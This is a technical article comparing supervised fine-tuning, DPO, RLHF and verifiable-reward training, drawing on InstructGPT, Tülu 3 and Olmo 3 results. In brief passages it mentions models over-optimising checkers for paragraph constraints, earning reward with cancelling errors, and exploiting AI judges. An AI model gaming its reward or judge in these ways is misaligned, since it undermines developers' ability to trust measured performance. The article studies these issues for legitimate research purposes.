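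There is better evidence that the size of the difference between the preferred and rejected traces matters. When the rejected traces came from the same model throughout, taking the preferred traces from stronger models hardly changed Nemotron's mathematics scores but steadily improved its results in science and programming. Lee and colleagues also had a model rate each trace on five qualities, then selected the pairs whose ratings differed most. Training on the top 5,000 pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500. The most reliable quality to select on was whether each step followed from the one before.

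### Is SFT a form of reward learning?

SFT and preference training differ less than they first appear to. DPO's formula for the implied reward, β log(p/p_ref), also applies to a model trained by SFT. In the three-story example with β = 1, the demonstrators' shares correspond to rewards of −0.92 for A, 0 for B and 0.92 for C. Preference training with those rewards would produce the same model.

This identity is too general to prove much, since it would apply equally to a model trained on nonsense. A stronger argument comes from the training step. The average SFT update can be written as

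E_demonstrators[∇ log p(y | x)] − E_model[∇ log p(y | x)]

Here ∇ is the direction that increases a quantity fastest. The second average is always zero, because probabilities add up to one, but including it shows that SFT has the same form as a comparison, with the demonstration as the preferred text and the model's own output as the rejected one. So the SFT step on story B lowered A the most, because the model wrote A most often.

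The experiments by Geng and colleagues fit this description. If SFT amounts to preferring the target to the model's own output, targets better than that output should help and worse ones should hurt. SFT on answers with nine sections increased the number of sections the model wrote, and SFT on answers with three reduced it. Targets drawn at random from the model's own output should have no effect on average. SFT on the model's own answers lowered its score slightly, but those answers were generated by always choosing the most likely next token, so they were not a random sample.

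By the same argument, the rejected text in SFT is always the model's own current output, so weak targets make a strong model worse. With preference data, the developer can pair the same target with an even weaker rejected text, which makes the target useful. SFT also uses no information about what readers think. Its implied reward for C is high only because demonstrators write C more often than the model does.

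### What a comparison leaves out

A preference label can't supply a good completion that nobody has sampled. Suppose there is a fourth story, D, with a reward of 5, and the model gives it a probability of 0.00001. At the preference optimum with β = 1, D becomes about 50 times as likely but still appears only once in roughly 1,900 samples. RLHF would have to sample D before it could reward it. InstructGPT's RLHF run used 256,000 completions, so if every prompt had a story like D, the run would have sampled two or three of them. One demonstration of D would raise its probability directly. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that a completion with zero probability under the starting model would stay at zero whatever its reward.

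The problem is worse for DPO on fixed pairs. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best model only if the data covers the completions of every model that training might produce. RLHF, which generates its own completions, needs the data to cover only what the best model would write. One remedy is to alternate between DPO and collecting new pairs from the current model.

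A label also doesn't record why the rater chose one answer over the other. In Zhao's example, a rater comparing two answers to a medical question prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits an important caveat. The label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution, or whether a longer answer would have been better still. The model has to infer this from many other pairs, and the choice of rejected answers limits what it can infer. If the rejected answers are all obviously bad, the model may learn the right format but not subtler things such as accuracy.

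A comparison within one prompt also doesn't test whether the model behaves consistently across similar prompts. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured this by writing nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts, such as asking for about 450 words instead of at least 400. A model passed a prompt only if it satisfied all ten versions. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4%, and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.0% to 22.2%. Passing ten tests is harder than passing one, and GPT-5 would have scored about 66% if its failures had been independent across versions. Still, the results show that even strong models can follow an instruction and then fail a close variant. If both completions in a preference pair miss the requested length, the label can only reflect some other difference between them.

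### When DPO and RLHF are equivalent

DPO's developers derived it from RLHF's optimum, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two are equivalent only if that optimum gives the preferred completion a higher probability than the rejected one. For a preferred completion w and a rejected completion l, this requires

log [p_ref(w | x) / p_ref(l | x)] > −[r(w) − r(l)] / β

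for every pair in the data. In words, the starting model must not favour the rejected completion so strongly that the reward can't overcome it. For stories C and A, the left side is −0.92 and the right side is −2/β, so the condition holds while β is below about 2.2. With β = 3, the RLHF optimum is 0.38 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.30 for C. The model still writes A more often than C, although readers prefer C 88% of the time.

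DPO can hide this problem because its loss measures improvement over the starting model, not whether the preferred completion is now more likely than the rejected one. Suppose the starting model makes a long rejected completion e⁵⁰ times as likely as the preferred one, and β is 0.1. Once training has halved the log-probability gap, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.08, but the rejected completion is still e²⁵ times as likely. The updates are much weaker by then, so training may stall before the preferred completion becomes the more likely one.

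Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives whenever the condition fails, which seems too strong. If many readers label each pair and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, DPO's loss is lowest exactly at RLHF's optimum, even with β = 3. The result is more convincing as a warning that both methods can produce a model that ranks the wrong completion above the right one.

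In practice the methods do diverge, partly because most pairs have only one label. DPO can then keep reducing its loss by widening the gap between the two completions without limit. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this left even the preferred completions with almost no probability. They propose adding a constraint that favours the preferred completion outright. SFT on the preferred completions before DPO should also help by raising their probability under the starting model, which makes the constraint easier to meet.

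## Which training gives the model that people prefer?

On requests from OpenAI's customers, people preferred the model trained on comparisons to models trained on task datasets nearly four times out of five. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data for this test, so all the models had the same base and size. Training on comparisons accounts for only part of this preference.

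### The test on customers' prompts

The FLAN data has about 1.2 million examples. The version of the T0 data the team used has 96 million, so they cut it to about a million. No model trained on the same example more than once.

The team used InstructGPT's reward model to score how successive versions of the FLAN and T0 models responded to a set of validation prompts, and kept the highest-scoring version of each. Both had trained on 896,000 examples. FLAN's score levelled off after about 400,000, so longer training would probably not have helped. If anything, selecting the versions this way favored FLAN and T0, because the reward model predicts what the labelers like.

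Labelers then compared each model's completions with those of a baseline, the same GPT-3 fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The test prompts came from customers who had no prompts in the training data.

| 175-billion-parameter model | Preferred to the SFT baseline (%) |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN data | 29.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 data | 26.8 |

In direct comparisons, labelers chose InstructGPT over the FLAN model 78% of the time and over the T0 model 79% of the time, with a margin of error of 4 points.

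For these customers, fine-tuning on the task datasets helped about as much as writing a good prompt. On a scale from 1 to 7, labelers rated the FLAN and T0 models, which were fine-tuned on nearly a million examples, above plain GPT-3. But they rated GPT-3 about as highly as those models when it had a good prompt with a few solved examples. That prompt came from a small competition in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for one.

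### Where the gap comes from

The SFT baseline had no preference training, yet it beat the FLAN and T0 models about 70% and 73% of the time. The team also chose the baseline's final version by reward-model score, and trained it on 13,000 demonstrations, compared with 896,000 task examples. Since all three models used the same loss function, a good part of InstructGPT's lead must come from its prompts and the style of its training answers.

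The Bradley-Terry formula, which converts win rates into reward differences, gives a rough estimate of the size of that part. It puts InstructGPT 1.02 above the SFT baseline and the FLAN model 0.86 below it. Demonstrations therefore account for a little under half the gap between the FLAN model and InstructGPT, and almost exactly half the gap between T0 and InstructGPT. These figures shouldn't be taken too literally, because the formula also implies that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, and labelers chose it only 78% of the time.

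The other half doesn't measure the effect of comparisons alone either, because the prompts also changed. The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, so some of the improvement may come from practice on more realistic requests.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the weak results of FLAN and T0. First, researchers build public datasets around tasks that software can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, public datasets can't easily match the variety of real users' requests. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Training on entailment labels doesn't prepare a model for that request, and a model trained to answer in a word or two will probably write too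 little.

Like InstructGPT's training prompts, the test prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. When they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, raters still preferred InstructGPT by a comfortable margin. The ratings of FLAN and T0, however, come from the InstructGPT prompts. Those two models might well have beaten InstructGPT on a test made up of entailment questions.

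People's preferences also depended a lot on the prompts. When the same project had models continue sentence fragments from a test of toxic language, labelers liked the SFT baseline least of the three large models compared, below even plain GPT-3. The team suspected that the SFT model's continuations were very short or degenerate.

The choice of judges seems to have mattered less. OpenAI's labelers both supplied the training data and judged the models, but a second group that had supplied none of the data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

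### What InstructGPT lost

InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. The table shows how the largest models scored with no solved examples in the prompt. Like SQuAD, DROP consists of questions about a passage, but DROP's questions often require counting or comparing numbers. The last column shows the finished InstructGPT, which was also trained to predict text from the pretraining data.

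| Test | GPT-3 | SFT on demonstrations | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, F1 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, F1 | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English, BLEU | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| RTE, accuracy | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

RLHF alone lowered scores by about 21 points on SQuAD and 15 on translation, but it raised accuracy on RTE, the entailment test, by 14 points. Adding pretraining text recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but it recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP. This remedy looks better when the prompt includes solved examples, because it then recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation.

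SFT also accounts for some of the tax. The model trained only on demonstrations lost nearly 12 points on DROP. With solved examples in the prompt, however, it scored 35.9 against GPT-3's 35.3, so it could evidently still do the task. The form of its answers probably caused the drop. Correct answers in DROP are short, such as "25 to 44", so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points for every extra word.

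A larger KL penalty, the more obvious remedy, did not fully restore performance on SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, measuring its divergence from the original GPT-3. Even when they raised the penalty to 100 times its usual size, performance did not fully recover, and the reward fell substantially. This makes sense because the penalty applies only to completions of customers' prompts, so it does not directly preserve the model's behavior on other text. Pretraining text covers a much wider range, and including it doubled the training time but hardly changed labelers' preferences.

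### The tax in a newer model

A similar loss can occur with DPO. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured it on three tasks involving company filings, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through SFT. The DPO objective included an extra SFT term that raised the probability of the preferred completions. Over eight training runs, the average changes in accuracy were:

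| Task | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a passage | −0.6 |
| Write a call to a software tool | −3.5 |
| Sort a request into one of five categories | −30 |

About two thirds of the preference pairs favored a detailed analysis of around 200 words over a shorter version without the figures and dates. The sorting task requires only a label, which is very different from those analyses. The pattern suggests that preference training does the most harm to tasks whose answers look least like the preferred completions. This is tentative because the results cover only three tasks and one small model, and no run omitted the extra SFT term to show how much it helped. The extraction task may also have been partly protected because it involved many of the same companies and filing sections as the preference data.

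Scoring can also make training appear to reduce a model's accuracy when it hasn't. Partway through training, accuracy on extraction appeared to drop to 62%, because the model often wrote "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan counted both forms as correct, accuracy was 99%.

The term "alignment tax" has broadened since Ouyang and colleagues used it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also applies it to the loss of variety in a model's completions. The survey argues that developers can limit the loss of capability by adjusting the strength of the reward and the mixture of training data.

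### Task data and conversations on the same base model

In 2022, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues trained Flan-PaLM, a much larger successor to FLAN. When people compared its answers to open-ended questions with those of its base model, they mostly preferred Flan-PaLM's. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning on task data improves a model, but it doesn't show how task data compares with demonstrations or preference labels.

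Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) thought the Flan-PaLM evaluation had largely neglected open-ended requests. Their paper, *How Far Can Camels Go?*, introduced the first Tülu models. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on twelve instruction datasets, individually and in mixtures. They always used SFT, so the differences between the models below come from the data, not the objective.

The datasets include Flan V2 (the Flan 2022 collection) and a separate set of its worked reasoning examples. Volunteers wrote Open Assistant's conversations. Alpaca contains instructions and answers from an OpenAI model, and GPT4-Alpaca has the same instructions with answers from GPT-4. ShareGPT contains conversations that users had with chatbots and chose to share. The table shows the average length of the training answers and the results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

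| Training data | Answer length (tokens) | Knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding | Open-ended win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | – |
| Flan V2 | 31.2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Worked reasoning | 53.2 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Alpaca | 64.6 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 161.8 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| Open Assistant | 212.5 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
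| ShareGPT | 357.8 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 |

The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's responses to those of OpenAI's Davinci-003 on 805 open-ended instructions. Training on Flan V2 gave the best knowledge score but the lowest win rate, 3.2%. Training on Open Assistant barely improved the model's knowledge but raised its win rate to 58.1%. Data with worked reasoning helped most with mathematics. No dataset was best at everything, and a mixture of seven had the highest average score.

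The two Alpaca rows are especially useful to compare because they use the same instructions. Replacing the original answers with GPT-4's raised the win rate from 21.9% to 63.1% without any preference labels. Some of that gain may be because GPT-4 was also the judge and rated answers in its own style higher.

Length probably explains another part of the preference. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in a response. Wang and colleagues don't believe GPT-4 judged responses only by their token counts, but they warn that its preferences can hide differences in the models' abilities.

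They also recruited 18 people, all researchers or students, to judge responses to 332 instructions. Besides comparing responses, the raters marked each one as acceptable if it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. One of the models they rated had 65 billion parameters and was trained only on data written by people, including Flan V2. Another had 7 billion and was also trained on answers from OpenAI's models. GPT-4 preferred the smaller model's responses to Davinci-003's in 48.6% of comparisons, and the larger model's in 43.4%. Yet the human raters found the larger model's responses acceptable more often, so a model can evidently win comparisons with an attractive style while making more mistakes.

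The Tülu results also show that something like an alignment tax can occur without any preference training. After SFT on ShareGPT, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on TyDi QA, a set of questions in 11 languages, fell from 56.8 to 31.6. Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to forgetting, since many of the datasets contain little or no text in languages other than English.

### Changing the method and keeping the task

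A clean test of the method would use the same prompts and answers for SFT and preference training, then ask people which model they prefer. The 2020 OpenAI summarisation project came fairly close, although summary length explained about a third of its feedback-trained model's advantage. Geng and colleagues also came fairly close when they compared SFT and DPO on the same preferred answers. However, those answers were deliberately weak, which puts SFT at a disadvantage, and a language model judged the open-ended responses.

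In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) asked how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and DPO. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on between 100 and 20,000 examples for each of four tasks: summarisation, helpful responses, following precise instructions and school mathematics. GPT-4o judged the models' outputs on the first two tasks, and outputs on the other two were scored automatically.

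With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. With more examples, it was usually better to use a larger share for comparisons. On every task except precise instructions, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. In mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

DPO on the base model without SFT gave poor results, particularly in mathematics. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, and DPO penalizes large departures from the model it starts with. Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the responses and found that DPO had encouraged some step-by-step reasoning but hadn't taught the required format. Moving 10% of the examples to SFT improved the mathematics results by 15 to 20%. These findings are consistent with the idea that preference training can do little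 with a good answer that the starting model almost never writes.

This study doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training method either. The SFT and DPO examples came from the same tasks but shared no prompts, because reusing prompts had given worse results in early experiments.

The source of the preference labels can matter as well as the method. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human with synthetic preference data at equal cost, training three base models with SFT followed by DPO. They priced a human comparison at $1.30, while a synthetic one, with both completions and the label produced by language models, cost one or two cents. At every budget they tried with both sources, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Human data overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, for two of the three models on helpfulness and for none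 on summarisation.

These results don't show that a model's labels are better than a person's, because the completions differ too. A fairly recent model wrote the synthetic summaries, while the human comparisons for summarisation came from the 2020 OpenAI project. A language model also judged the results, but on a small sample of helpfulness responses it agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (80%).

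Training on a small amount of human data could make a model worse. Before training, the Qwen 2.5 model won 41% of its comparisons with the reference summaries. After training on 230 human-labeled pairs it won only 20%, and it needed about 6,000 pairs to recover its original win rate. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set can damage an ability the base model already has before there is enough data to improve it. The other two models, which could barely summarise before training, showed no such drop.

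## How do current training pipelines use both?

Developers now often start with SFT on a broad mixture of prompts and responses, follow it with preference training, and finish with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The order can vary. The developers of Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, ran reinforcement learning before DPO, according to *Represented but misread* (2026).

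### Tülu 3, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released Tülu 3 in November 2024 with its data, its code and the model from each training stage. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tülu 3* how they trained it from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models.

The SFT stage used 939,344 prompts. Some came from public collections, such as WildChat, which records real users' conversations with chatbots. Language models wrote many of the others. To vary these prompts, the team gave GPT-4o short descriptions of people, drawn from about 250,000, and asked for a problem to suit each one. They kept existing responses by people or strong models and had GPT-4o write most of the missing ones. Removing one kind of data mainly hurt the skill it was meant to teach. The 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1 without the mathematics data, and its AlpacaEval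 2 score fell from 12.4 to 7.5 without WildChat.

The DPO stage used 271,409 pairs for the same model. For most prompts, four models from a large pool each wrote a response, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random response with a lower average became the rejected one. Adding new prompts improved the results, but adding more pairs for the same prompts made little difference. The team also tried PPO with a reward model, which scored slightly lower than DPO and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one.

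The last stage, RLVR, used 29,946 prompts. Half were school and competition math problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. The other half were instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
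| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

DPO raised the average by about 4 points, and more than two fifths of that came from AlpacaEval 2, which a language model judges. RLVR added less than half a point. The gains on its three target tests, GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, total more than the overall improvement, so scores on the other nine tests fell slightly on balance. Even the target gains are weak evidence of improvement on unfamiliar problems, because the training problems closely resembled the test problems and the team chose the final checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores.

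RLVR also used the most compute of the three stages for this model. The final run took 520 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for SFT and 80 for DPO. The 70-billion-parameter model's average stayed at 76.2 after RLVR. The 405-billion-parameter model benefited more. Its MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 during DPO, then rose to 67.3 with RLVR.

### An answer key that only scores

RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF and replaces the reward model with a checking program. In Tülu 3, training increases the average of

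v(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

where v is 10 if the completion y is correct and 0 if it is not. The reference model p_ref is the model after DPO. For a GSM8K problem, the software extracts the last number in the completion and compares it with the recorded answer.

Suppose a school problem has the answer 42. If the SFT target is just "42", the model learns to produce the number without any working. To teach the working through SFT, somebody has to write it out. In RLVR, the model writes its own working, so the answer key needs only the number.

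| | The key as a target (SFT) | The key as a score (RLVR) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the solution | Necessary if the model is to write them | Unnecessary |
| Form of the answer | The exact text to copy | Anything the checker can match |
| Other correct solutions | Tend to lose probability | Earn the same reward |
| A wrong answer in the key | Becomes the text the model copies | Usually leaves good solutions without a reward |
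| The starting model | Need not be able to solve the problem | Must solve it at least occasionally |

If the answer key wrongly gives 24, RLVR rewards the model only when it makes the same mistake, so the problem is usually just wasted. A different weakness of RLVR is that it checks only the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out earns the full reward. Likewise, a checker for "exactly three paragraphs" tests only the number of paragraphs, and Lambert and colleagues report over-optimisation on prompts with such constraints.

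Despite the different use of the key, the training step is close to SFT. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the KL penalty is left aside, the direction that increases the average reward fastest is

E_model[v(x, y) ∇ log p(y | x)]

Wrong solutions contribute nothing to this average, and each correct one contributes its ordinary SFT step. RLVR therefore resembles SFT on the model's own correct solutions, filtered by the answer key. In practice, the algorithm first subtracts an estimate of the expected reward from each reward, so wrong solutions also become less likely.

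Many current methods estimate the expected reward by sampling several solutions to the same problem and taking their average. If all the solutions are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) give the probability that a group of G solutions contains both kinds, when each has a probability p of being right:

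1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight solutions, this is 99% for p = 0.5, 57% for p = 0.1 and 8% for p = 0.01. It is also 8% for p = 0.99, so very easy problems are as uninformative as very hard ones.

Preference data played a small part even in Tülu 3's RLVR stage. The team got the best results by initializing PPO's value function from a reward model trained on preferences. Adding that reward model's scores to the reward made results worse.

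### Olmo 3

Ai2's Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, and this time the institute also published the data and code for the base model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how they made two main versions in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the approximate amounts of data for the smaller size:

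| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.3 million reasoning traces | The same traces, then 2.2 million examples without reasoning |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | 260,000 pairs |

Both versions then went through RLVR. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the developers started Instruct from the Think model's SFT checkpoint because this improved its mathematics and code without making its answers longer. They also discarded RLVR problems that the model already solved too often.

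Ettinger and colleagues report that Think improved at each of its three training stages. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 43.8 on MATH, and the finished Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2. The scores come from different test suites, so the difference is only a rough measure of what the later training added.

For Olmo 3.1, Ai2 extended the last training stage, reinforcement learning, of the 32-billion-parameter Think model by 21 days on 224 GPUs. Data Phoenix, a technology news site, reports gains of more than 5 points on AIME (a mathematics competition), 4 on logic puzzles and more than 20 on IFBench (a test of following precise instructions). Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the original model cost $2.75 million, including pretraining, at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the extension cost about $226,000.

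### Where the task datasets went

Tülu 3's SFT mixture still included 89,982 prompts from the Flan 2022 collection, or 9.6% of the total. Lambert and colleagues chose the collection for variety and listed it under knowledge recall.

FLAN's influence on the loss was probably much smaller than 9.6%, because the team weighted every token equally and FLAN's answers are short, averaging 31 tokens in the first Tülu experiments. If the other responses averaged 300 tokens, FLAN supplied only about 1% of the terms in the loss.

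FLAN also contributed 12,141 prompts to the pool for the DPO stage, where new responses from language models replaced the recorded answers. The same prompt could therefore have a ground-truth answer in one stage and a preference label in the next.

In Olmo 3, training on tasks begins before SFT. The midtraining stage covers 100 billion tokens, which Ettinger and colleagues describe as high-quality pretraining text combined with "substantial task data" for mathematics, code, general-knowledge questions and instruction following. They included instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for the later stages. This material is similar in kind to FLAN, though it may not include FLAN itself.

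At the 1% share used in OctoThinker's mixture, a 100-billion-token training stage would include a billion tokens of instruction data. FLAN's original fine-tuning in 2021 used about 246 million tokens in total.

Older task datasets have also become tests for base models. Ai2 now compares base models during development on a suite that includes HellaSwag, Winogrande, SQuAD and DROP. HellaSwag and Winogrande were earlier used as held-out tasks for FLAN and T0.

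Task data in midtraining can also distort experiments on reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewards unrelated to correctness worked as well as true ones, and the midtraining data may have contained the test problems. In such cases, reinforcement learning may mostly bring out answers the model has already seen. To allow cleaner experiments, Ai2 also released RL-Zero, a set of models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the Olmo 3 base model, and removed problems that overlapped with the base model's training data.

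### Beyond mathematics and code

Tülu 3 had already gone beyond mathematics by including constraints, such as writing three paragraphs, that are checked against a rule instead of a recorded answer. In 2025, Ai2 extended its method to code and general chat for Olmo 3. A program can test code but can't check most conversations, and Ettinger and colleagues class some of the prompts as non-verifiable. The reward for those prompts has to come from some kind of judgement, which brings back the risk that a model will exploit its judge.

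Puzzles are easier to add because software can generate the problems and check the answers. Zhang and colleagues used RLVE, a collection of nearly 400 puzzle environments. Each has a difficulty setting, a program that generates new problems and a program that verifies answers. Some of the problems have no reference answer, so the verifier tests whether a proposed answer meets the problem's conditions. The team also trained models on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto marked squares, where software can check a solution by replaying the moves.

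These extensions work where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For the story about the bear at the beach, a program could check the length and perhaps whether a seal appears, but not whether the story is good, so such requests still depend on comparisons.

### Who makes the comparisons

In these two pipelines, language models have largely replaced people as judges. GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000 according to Geng and colleagues, which is under four cents per preference pair, although GPT-4o usually had to rate four responses to produce one pair. Human comparisons for the same number of pairs would have cost about $353,000 at the $1.30 each that Banerjee and colleagues assumed.

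The choice of judge made little difference to the trained model. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. Average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. The top three scores were within 0.3 points of each other, about as much as the 8-billion-parameter model's average varied when the team changed only the random seed for SFT. A cheaper judge therefore looks like a safe choice, though these scores don't measure how well any of the five judges agrees with people.

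For Olmo 3, Ai2 stopped using a judge for much of the preference data and adopted delta learning, which assumes that a larger model's answer is better than a smaller one's. All of the Think version's pairs were made this way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 such pairs in the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version's data. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4.1 judged other pairs, choosing among answers from 23 open models.

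People still influence the result through the prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces part of the Instruct data list, which includes 302,406 SFT examples and 30,248 preference pairs from WildChat. Human feedback in the judges' own training presumably also influenced their standards.

The price of labels also leaves out the computation needed to generate training data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that the developers of Olmo 3 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate SFT and DPO data and filter RLVR prompts. Training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the data generation ran on older, slower chips and served the whole Olmo 3 family. Still, replacing human writers and judges with models has shifted a large part of the cost to computation.

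The open pipelines are weak evidence about how the largest commercial developers work. Lambert and colleagues found in November 2024 that developers had not published the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. A company with millions of users and a large budget has less reason to avoid human comparisons than a non-profit. Ai2's use of AI judges therefore doesn't show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have stopped paying people to compare responses.

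### How SFT limits what comes after

Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, and SFT largely determines what those outputs are. More SFT can improve a model's accuracy but still make it a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions and saved it at several points. The table compares these saved versions before any reinforcement learning. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and is zero when the model is certain.

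| | Too little SFT | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Token entropy | 0.281 | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH problems solved in one attempt (%) | 9.7 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Further problems solved in repeated attempts (points) | 13.7 | 15.3 | 11.2 |

If every token were a choice between two options, an entropy of 0.184 nats would mean that the model takes the less likely option about 4.5% of the time, or nine times in a 200-token solution. At 0.024 nats, it would do so about 0.4% of the time, or less than once per solution. Eight attempts at a problem then tend to be nearly the same, so they succeed or fail together and the model gets no training signal from them.

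The model with 32 passes had the best accuracy before reinforcement learning but gained much less from it than the model with 2 passes, on tasks both like and unlike the training problems. Liu and colleagues also found that the 32-pass model's updates had larger gradients but changed its parameters less. They partly repaired the damage by averaging its parameters with the base model's and resetting the neurons that contributed most to its overconfident predictions.

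Thirty-two passes is a lot compared with the two in Tülu 3's SFT, though OpenAI trained GPT-3 on its labelers' demonstrations for sixteen. The experiment shows that repetition can hurt later training, but how much repetition it takes probably depends on the model and the amount of data.

Preference training can also make later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) easier. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on GSM8K from a model before and after DPO, and both versions reached the same reward on the training problems. The version without DPO moved further from its starting point to get there, and the stronger starting model usually did better on test problems.

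The choice of SFT examples matters too, even when every solution is correct. Zhang and colleagues summarized each solution's steps numerically, using features such as how often it splits a problem into cases and the order of its steps. They selected two sets of the same size from one pool of solutions, one with widely spread summaries and one with similar summaries. They then trained a model on each set and gave both models the same reinforcement learning.

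On kinds of RLVE puzzle absent from SFT, the Olmo 3 7B model trained on varied solutions beat the other model by 16.9 points in the share of problems solved within eight attempts. Over the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. The varied sets still led by 3.4 to 6.2 points across ten mathematics tests when one Qwen model wrote every solution, so the benefit didn't depend on mixing solutions from several models.

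A set of deliberately similar solutions is a weak baseline, and the Olmo result comes from a single run of each kind. But the method also beat random selection on three public datasets, so the weak baseline doesn't fully explain its advantage.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on varied examples gives reinforcement learning more problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. They tested this on 64 mathematics problems before the reinforcement learning stage. The model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 35 of them (54.7%), compared with 30 (46.9%) for the other model. Their explanation fits the formula for mixed groups, but a difference of five problems is weak evidence for it.

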